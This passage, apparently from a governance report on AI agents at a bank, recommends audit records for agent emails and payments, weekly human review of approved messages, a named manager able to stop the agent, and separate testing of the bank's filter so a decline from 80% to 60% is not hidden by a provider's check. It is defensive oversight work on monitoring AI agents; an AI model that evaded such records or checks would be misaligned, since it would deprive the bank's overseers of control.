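Before an agent sends an email outside the bank or moves money, the vendor's server could save a short record of the rule's version, the name of the person at the bank who approved that version, the email's score and the reason for the verdict. It should do this for approvals as well as refusals, but the bank doesn't need a full explanation for every search an agent runs. The record wouldn't need to contain the email itself, so it could add very little sensitive data to the vendor's files.

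Bank staff should then read these records, including a random sample of approved emails each week, because employees complain about denials but not about bad emails that go through. One named manager should be responsible for the rules and have the power to stop the agent, with enough time and technical help to use that power. APRA expects risk and audit teams to have the skills and tools to assess AI systems independently.

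Finally, the bank should test its own filter separately from the provider's check. If it measures only the two together, its filter's performance could fall from 80% to 60% while the combined result still looks better than before the bank added the provider's check. Separate tests would reveal the decline in time to fix it and show how much protection the bank would have left if the provider's check stopped working.
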